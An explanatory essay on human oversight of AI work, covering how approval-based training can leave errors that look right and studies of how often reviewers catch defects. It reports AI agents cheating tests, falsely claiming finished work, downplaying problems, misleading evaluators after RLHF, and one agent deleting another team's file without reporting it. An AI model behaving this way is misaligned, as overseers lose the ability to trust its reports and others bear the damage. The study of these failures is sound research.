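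As with the Hodge conjecture, the statement can take far longer to read. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the most exotic groups. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

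People also have to trust the program that does the checking. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's proof checker. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug in the checker to avoid a hard proof, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless told to. Lean's developers now supply several separately written checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of these under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, its method can't accept a false theorem. A second version of that checker, in another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first.

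Proof is harder to use on ordinary software, because someone must first say exactly what the software should do. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used AI agents to rewrite parts of CPython, the main program that runs Python code, in Lean. Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so the agents tested each Lean version against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. Writing proofs forced the agents to deal with odd cases that the manual hardly covers. But matching the existing program doesn't show that the program does what users need. Wentworth similarly argues that stating what he wants from a contractor's code in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would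 still distrust the assumptions.

### From proofs to arguments

Carlsmith divides research into three groups by how well people can evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research, as he calls it, is the easiest to judge, and success there means improving a clear measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Normal science is harder to judge, and reviewers ask whether an experiment was well conducted and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, is the hardest, and people mostly have to think about the arguments.

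Carlsmith puts mathematics in the middle of his three groups, because mathematicians have strong, established ways of judging proofs. A computer-checked proof of a well-vetted statement now arguably belongs above all three. A measurement can improve while the thing people care about gets worse, and Carlsmith notes that AI systems already cheat on coding tasks by getting around the tests.

Experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging work in fields where they can run many experiments. He thinks the record is weaker in economics, where controlled experiments are often impossible, and in parts of theoretical physics that make no testable predictions. He sees much less agreement and clear progress in philosophy. He ranks these fields by the checks available rather than by how much deep thinking the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity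 was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because astronomers could test its predictions.

Wentworth objected that conceptual mistakes also affect ordinary experiments. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would have given the same two numbers. He believes one experiment didn't measure what the experimenters assumed it did. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it. Wentworth accepted that he could usually confirm a missing idea once an AI had named it, but he can't confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing.

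Alignment research includes work of all three kinds. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do a lot of the experimental work, which people can judge fairly well, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. The order in which AI systems improve may help. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects AI to become much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify, so many superhuman outputs should appear first where good checks exist. But Carlsmith also considers the possibility that developers will train systems on those tasks until their abilities carry over to fields where people judge poorly. Overseers would then receive superhuman arguments about questions that no proof or experiment can settle, and Carlsmith worries more about deliberate deception from systems that powerful.

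## Does selection for approval leave the errors that look right?

Review can remove most severe errors and still leave mostly errors that are hard to see. Suppose a batch of AI outputs contains 100 severe errors. Ninety are easy to see, and reviewers catch 95 percent of them. The other ten are hard to see, and reviewers catch 20 percent of them.

| | Severe errors | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
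| **Easy to see** | 90 | 95% | 4.5 |
| **Hard to see** | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| **All** | 100 | 87.5% | 12.5 |

Hard-to-see errors were a tenth of the original batch but make up 64 percent of the survivors (8 out of 12.5). If reviewers improved and caught 99 percent of the easy errors, fewer than one easy error would remain, and 90 percent of the survivors would be hard to see.

Review still removed 87.5 out of 100 errors. But someone who studies only the failures that got past it will find mostly subtle ones, even if AI systems rarely make subtle errors. Review can only leave behind errors that the AI made, so what remains also depends on how many subtle errors the AI makes.

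### From filtering to training

Selection for approval is any process that keeps outputs because reviewers like them. Rejecting bad outputs is the mildest form and never adds a hidden error, but picking the best-looking of many drafts can. Suppose one draft plan in twenty leaves out a safety margin, which makes it look cheaper than any sound draft, and the overseer doesn't notice the omission. An overseer who asks for a single draft has a 5 percent chance of getting a flawed one. If they ask for ten and pick the one that looks best, the chance is 40 percent, because they will pick a flawed draft whenever the ten include one.

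Training on ratings goes further, because it changes which errors the model makes. Suppose a shortcut adds *g* points to an output's rating when raters miss it and costs *l* points when they catch it, which happens with probability *c*. On average, training favours the shortcut if

(1 − *c*) × *g* > *c* × *l*.

Suppose a shortcut loses 10 points when raters catch it (*l* = 10). If they catch it 95 percent of the time, training will discourage it unless it adds more than 190 points when missed. If they catch it 20 percent of the time, training will encourage it if it adds more than 2.5 points when missed. The same training can therefore drive out visible errors and encourage hidden ones. But if a hidden error adds nothing to the rating when missed (*g* = 0), training weakly discourages it, because even an occasional catch lowers its average rating.

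Agreeing with the user is one such shortcut. Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's rating data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training on those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in the ratings makes the model's behaviour drift.

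In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users so much that it had become unreliable. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to act. A bias that raters reward in single answers can become visible when people look at many answers together.

### An experiment on persuasion

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to reject. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

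The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model built for that task and one with a reward model built from general user preferences. For programming, they first observed that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the collection, as a stand-in for human approval.

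The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both times.

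| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate.

Training also changed the kind of errors the model made. Before training, its argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read after training and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for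 first. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its outputs were correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for the experiment's question-answering task and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward model never received the passage. The model being trained received only the first few hundred words, which in nearly nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

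Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, gave the full passage to both model and judge, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70 percent (guessing would give 50), and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't have been its only cause. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

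Chandna and colleagues published the original team's reply with their critique. The team said it had withheld the passage from the judge on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that cutting long inputs is common in training software. The critics pointed out that the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and called its method standard.

The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence about judges who can't tell true answers from false ones, as may be true of people judging superhuman outputs. But a superhuman model would know much more than its judge, and the model in this experiment knew little more than its judge. Neither team tested a model that had read the whole passage against a judge that hadn't. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead,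 and say this has already happened in products tuned on users' reactions.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar tension with a different measure. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 percent of its replies got the top rating, a 48 percent increase. In a set of shopping conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The study did not measure how often people accepted a severe error as a result.

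### Research that AI does on AI

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the argument to a plan for making very powerful AI safe. Under the plan, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next and to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents. The researchers argue that the plan could lead developers to trust a dangerous system even if the agents doing the work aren't scheming.

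They are concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge the results. Safety research includes several hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what those tests imply. Another such task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

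The agents could make an error in a single piece of research that reviewers miss, which the paper calls an output-level failure. An aggregation-level failure can happen even when each piece is sound on its own. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about six in a million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 30 percent. Assuming independence would then greatly understate the risk, a mistake investors also make when their risks are linked.

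Human researchers make both kinds of error too. The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to spot:

- Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
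- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to repeat the same mistake across many studies.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers may have to rush, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden links between results.
- A solution for superintelligent AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

The paper supports most of these reasons only by argument. The first and third follow from how developers train the agents, but the paper doesn't measure either effect, and the fifth is a prediction. For the second, it cites evidence that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test might leak information in ways a reviewer wouldn't check. For the fourth, it cites a 2012 review of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

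According to the paper, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success, but not that people find such errors harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues say that many are still relatively easy to catch.

### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

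The second reason has some support from outside AI safety. Schneier and Sanders point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that people design their checks around human error. Casinos rotate dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Human mistakes also tend to cluster, so a student who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and may admit they don't know the subject.

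The language models of early 2025 made errors more evenly across topics than people do, and stated them with full confidence. A reviewer who checked a few answers and found them good therefore learned less about the rest than they would have from a person's work.

But unfamiliar mistakes are often blatant. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a model claiming that cabbages eat goats, which any reader would reject. They suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, partly by penalising errors that people find unintelligible. That would make existing checks more useful, but it would also remove some of the most noticeable errors and could make the remaining ones harder to find.

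### Wrong without any intent to deceive

In 2025 John Wentworth described how such errors could lead to a catastrophe. An AI company builds a system that can speed up research and asks it how to make superintelligence safe. The answer looks good but has a flaw, and the company's safety team doesn't understand the problem well enough to find it. Nor can they test the answer without building a superintelligence, which could kill them if the answer is wrong. They believe they have a solution, and the company builds the superintelligence. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late. The first AI never tries to deceive anyone. Wentworth considers this a more likely route to disaster than deliberate scheming by early systems.

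One critic asked why an AI that produces bad safety research would produce good ideas for making AI more powerful, and argued that if both were bad, the company would never reach superintelligence. Defenders of the scenario answered that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model perform better and throw away the ideas that fail. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research similarly wrote that developers can check progress in AI's abilities against measures such as revenue, but can check alignment only with fallible human judgement.

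Others hoped that success in testable fields would carry over to safety research, since an AI that solves old puzzles in physics or biology clearly isn't just good at sounding right. Wentworth's side of the debate expected the same AI to do well where people can check its work and badly where they can't, because its training would have rewarded different things in the two cases. Nobody has settled how far good performance carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith would include this question in the experimental work he hopes AI systems can do first. Better AI critics might also find the flaws, unless they share the blind spots of the AI that produced the work.

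A further reply was that an AI as capable as a good safety researcher would know when its own argument was weak and, if it wanted to be right, would say so. That would prevent Wentworth's disaster if the company listened. But raters may score an admission of failure lower than a convincing answer, so training on approval could discourage the honesty this reply depends on. Another participant doubted that honesty would help much, since some people already believe they have solved the problem without an AI persuading them.

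Reviewers may also adjust for errors they can't see. In the discussion under an online summary of the Bowkis paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reader expected people to know that AI research contained hidden errors and to trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view the main harm is wasted work, as it is when an overseer rejects whatever they don't understand. But the adjustment keeps people safe only if they know roughly how much to distrust the work, which is hard to estimate when they can't find the errors.

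### When reviewers' mistakes matter

Selection for approval hides errors only under certain conditions, one of which is that reviewers make systematic mistakes. Weak checks can combine into a stronger one when they are independent, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of a catastrophe detector, but ten reviewers who all look for the same signs may do no better than one. Similarly, when a model is trained on many people's ratings, the raters' random mistakes mostly average out, but the model learns any preference they all share.

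The other condition is that nothing else corrects the mistake. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness improved because its reward didn't depend on hurried judgement. Training can reward true correctness for many programs and all formal proofs, though a model can sometimes cheat a test, just as it can fool a person.

People also correct mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but the authors think alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found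 the error.

Selection for approval does leave errors that look right if their first effect is a catastrophe. But many severe errors have milder forms that appear earlier. An AI that leaves safety margins out of its designs for dams would probably leave them out of its designs for garden sheds too, and when some sheds fell down, people would start checking the dams.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems argued in the online discussion that careful testing could find many of these failures. Testers list the situations that matter, measure how many they have tried and keep looking for ones they left out. Each failure they find becomes a routine check for the next system. The engineer did not claim the list could ever be complete, and expected the hardest cases to be systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

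## How often do people catch errors in work done by current AI?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers catch hidden errors in code from an AI agent. They had 36 people use the agent on six short Python tasks, each requiring a single function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions.

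The researchers controlled what the agent produced, so that each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code with a blatant defect in two. Participants could submit a function only after it passed a set of automatic checks. Code with a silent defect passed these checks from the start, while code with a blatant defect failed them and came with a comment that pointed out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

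Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where a silent defect remained.

The researchers give no such figure for the blatant defects, and write only that participants "readily identified" faulty code when the failure was visible. The rate was presumably close to 100 percent, since participants had to pass the checks before handing anything in. But the checks had already found the defect and the comment had explained it, so the comparison shows how much a failing check helps, but not how many of these defects people would have noticed by themselves.

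### The missing refunds

One task was to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. With some invented amounts, three possible tests come out like this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| A charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
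| A charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Someone who ran only the top two tests might feel they had been careful, since one of them covers a special case. Of the tests, only the one with a refund exposes the defect, though a person could also find it by reading the code.

In the blatant version of the same task, the code returned an empty result. If a business used it, nobody would get a bill, and the staff would soon find out. The silent version would produce normal-looking bills that overcharged everyone who'd had a refund. It would get fewer bills wrong, but the errors could continue for much longer.

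Participants caught the refund defect more often than any other:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
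| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |

The defect that almost everyone missed was a "<=" (less than or equal to) where the code needed "<", which made the program merge a class that ended at ten with another that began at ten. People's average confidence was similar on all six tasks, between 3.8 and 4.5, so it was little help in telling which code needed more attention.

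Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

### Where the checking went wrong

Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so refusal to check doesn't explain why they missed defects. In 23 cases, the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases, participants investigated a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those investigations produced evidence that revealed the defect.

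Even then, five people had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant. In the other 30 cases the participant recognised the defect, but four of these defects were not fixed. Participants fixed two more defects without going through these steps.

People most often missed defects because they didn't think of a test that would reveal them. Thinking of the right test should be even harder for superhuman work, which is discouraging for oversight. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

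Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have resolved the other defects with five more minutes.

People also did better after seeing their mistakes. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, while their average confidence on these tasks barely changed. One participant said failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

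This was a small study with short tasks and planted defects, and only seven participants rated themselves advanced. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Professionals working on their own company's software would know it better and have more to lose, and colleagues might also review the code. But AI agents now often produce far more than one function at a time.

### When errors are rare

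Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. A single success may have been enough to relax them. But that second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all task orders, participants fixed close to 40 percent of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

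Visual search, a different kind of task, provides better evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when there are fewer to find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to end each search sooner.

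If the same rates held for someone reviewing AI outputs, the reviewer would miss 3.5 errors per 100 outputs when half of the outputs had a severe error (7 percent of 50), and 0.3 when one in a hundred did (30 percent of 1). The more reliable AI would still be much safer per output, but missed errors would fall only about twelvefold, while errors made would fall fiftyfold. An organisation that responded by giving the AI twelve times as much work would let through about as many errors as before.

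Those exact rates are unlikely to hold for code or research, which people review over minutes or days rather than at a glance. But the same effect may lead people to catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the Python study. Two-thirds of the code that participants received had some defect, and they learned midway that they had missed things, whereas people who use a good AI agent will usually see far fewer errors.

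### Trusting the machine

Unlike Wolfe's searchers, who had no machine advice, people overseeing AI usually see its answer before they have formed their own view, which leaves them open to automation bias.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue against relying on a human overseer. People watch a system less closely when it has been reliable. Users who have to approve an AI agent's actions one after another can develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes. The paper also takes up what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called, in 1983, an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when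 they have to step in.

People sometimes choose to check AI's work less carefully, which can be a sensible way to save time on work that doesn't matter much. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular user of AI described checking at first and then becoming "mindless" once the work seemed good. Another interviewee said that a reference to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it", which a subtle failure wouldn't do.

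Training in the use of AI doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors with unaltered advice scored about 85 percent.

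The trial doesn't show how often doctors accept wrong advice. The scores cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably larger than the average drop. The comparison group also had the unaltered advice on those three cases, so part of the gap may come from the other group losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated these two effects. Still, doctors who knew how to diagnose patients and had learned that AI makes mistakes scored lower when given the bad advice.

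### Advice that looks the same when it is wrong

A reader without the doctors' knowledge has to judge advice partly by how it looks. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Relying on these signs would be harmless if wrong answers were clumsier than right ones.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether features that a user can see distinguish a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. They used the model that Apple supplies to app developers, which is small enough to run on the user's own device. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a program to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using only 15 visible features,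 such as length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence.

The program scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate a right answer above a wrong one about 55 percent of the time. A more flexible program scored 0.57. Scores for three other small models ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. The Apple model's own confidence was no help, since it averaged about 99 percent on factual questions, most of which the model got wrong. When a question was based on something false, such as a property of a thing that doesn't exist, the model answered confidently 69 percent of the time.

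None of the 15 features captured the meaning of the answer, and no people served as judges. Anyone who knew the subject could have rejected many of the wrong answers immediately. The model is also far weaker than the best current systems, and short answers leave little room for stylistic clues. The result supports only the narrow claim that people who don't know the subject can't rely on how an answer looks to know when to be careful.

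Asking the same question more than once worked better. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each factual question and withheld the answer when the samples disagreed too much, accuracy rose from 43 to 83 percent, but the system answered only 28 percent of the questions. The method would also miss any error that the model makes every time.

### Work that looks finished

In the Python study, no one tried to talk readers out of looking for the planted defects. But real AI agents often describe their own work, and their descriptions can mislead. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and left out the parts of a task that were hardest to get right.

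In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to redesign a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model presented the leftover code as a benefit, saying it preserved "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the requested change, the model answered that it hadn't.

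These problems turned up mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on such tasks, and doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging the work. Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers, which caught some of the problems but sometimes accepted the misleading write-ups. The post is one person's account of unusually demanding use and gives few counts, so other users may see much less of this.

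*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) includes a similar story, told by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to go through and correct. The agent supplied a full report saying it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. A person reading the report would have had no reason to object. The record of which files the agent had opened revealed the false claim, and checking that record took no skill in judging the files.

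### How often AI agents cheat

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 percent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected similar ones to persist on work that is very hard to check. By December 2026 there were newer models and some systematic measurements. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent.

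Cheating rates varied much more across all 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent (uncertainty range 1.2 to 7.8). In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

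The best current agents therefore rarely cheat, at least in tests like these. But the tracker counts only cheating that its designers know how to recognise, and it doesn't measure how often agents oversell honest but poor work. Greenblatt had predicted that developers would fix problems that are easy to notice and measure sooner than those that are harder to detect. The low scores fit that prediction, but they don't show whether the harder problems have improved too.

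Overseers also can't rely on asking the agent, as Greenblatt did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports on cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking skill. Every model the institute examined tried to cheat some of the time. When asked about it afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The researchers found the attempts by having another AI read the full record of each run. That AI may have missed some, so they regard their counts as minimums.

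How often a model cheats also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. An overseer who catches one bad output may therefore still face many copies of it if other agents have seen it.

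Copies might at least be easier to notice than a single case. An agent working alone and cheating at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would cheat in less than one in a hundred runs. Tools were about that rare in the hardest version of Wolfe's experiment, where people who knew exactly what they were looking for missed three in ten of them.

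## How often do code review and testing catch severe software defects?

Programmers checked one another's code for decades before AI agents wrote any of it, and researchers have measured how well such review works. Their studies involve longer code and more experienced reviewers than the Python experiment, and some use real projects in which nobody planted the flaws. Most of the severe defects the researchers examine are vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can use to cause harm.

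### What each check can find

In code review, another programmer reads a change before it joins the main program. The reviewer can notice almost any kind of problem, from an unclear name to a missing security check, but has to imagine what the code will do when it runs. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. Some said that certain vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs, and others said they couldn't check outside libraries whose code wasn't in front of them.

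Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. It can expose faults that reviewers overlooked, but it misses any that those inputs don't trigger, such as Apple's "goto fail" bug.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for known patterns, such as a call to an unsafe function. Thomas (2018), in *Security Code Review with Static Analysis Techniques*, notes that these tools raise many false alarms and can't find flaws specific to one application unless someone writes rules for them. For example, without a rule that only managers can approve payments, a tool wouldn't flag code that lets other employees approve them.

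*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60 percent of product defects. If testing then caught half of the rest, a figure assumed here for illustration, a fifth of all defects would reach users. But the estimate counts mild and severe defects together. If severe defects are a small share of the total, reviews could catch 60 percent overall while catching nearly all of the severe ones or almost none.

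### A famous flaw and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The change was about 140 lines long and contained one of two vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't mention security beforehand.

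Both flaws came from trusting what a user typed. In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command. An attacker could type part of a command instead of an employee number and get records they shouldn't see. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. For instance, someone who booked minus five days off might end up with five extra days. Reviewers could see all the code they needed to find either flaw, and checking the input would fix both.

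After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL injection** | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| **Unchecked number** | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 reviewers missed the flaw. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. The paper describes reviewers as seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate in the first review was about three times as high.

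Most often, people who found the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. They seem to have recognised a pattern rather than worked out how much harm the code could do.

An attack on a database can usually do more damage than a few extra days of holiday, so the more severe of these two flaws was also the easier to find. Severity may have helped indirectly, since SQL injection is well known partly because it has done so much harm. But a new kind of flaw has no history of harm for reviewers to learn from.

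### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Some reviewers miss vulnerabilities because they are looking for other things. When Braz and Bacchelli asked developers which issues they focus on in a review, only 9 of 182 mentioned security. After the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether asking reviewers to focus on security helps them find vulnerabilities. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group got no special instructions. The researchers told the others to focus on security, and also gave some of them a checklist.

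| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| **Focus on security** | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| **Same, with a general checklist** | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| **Same, with a checklist tailored to this code** | 41 | 46% | 68% |

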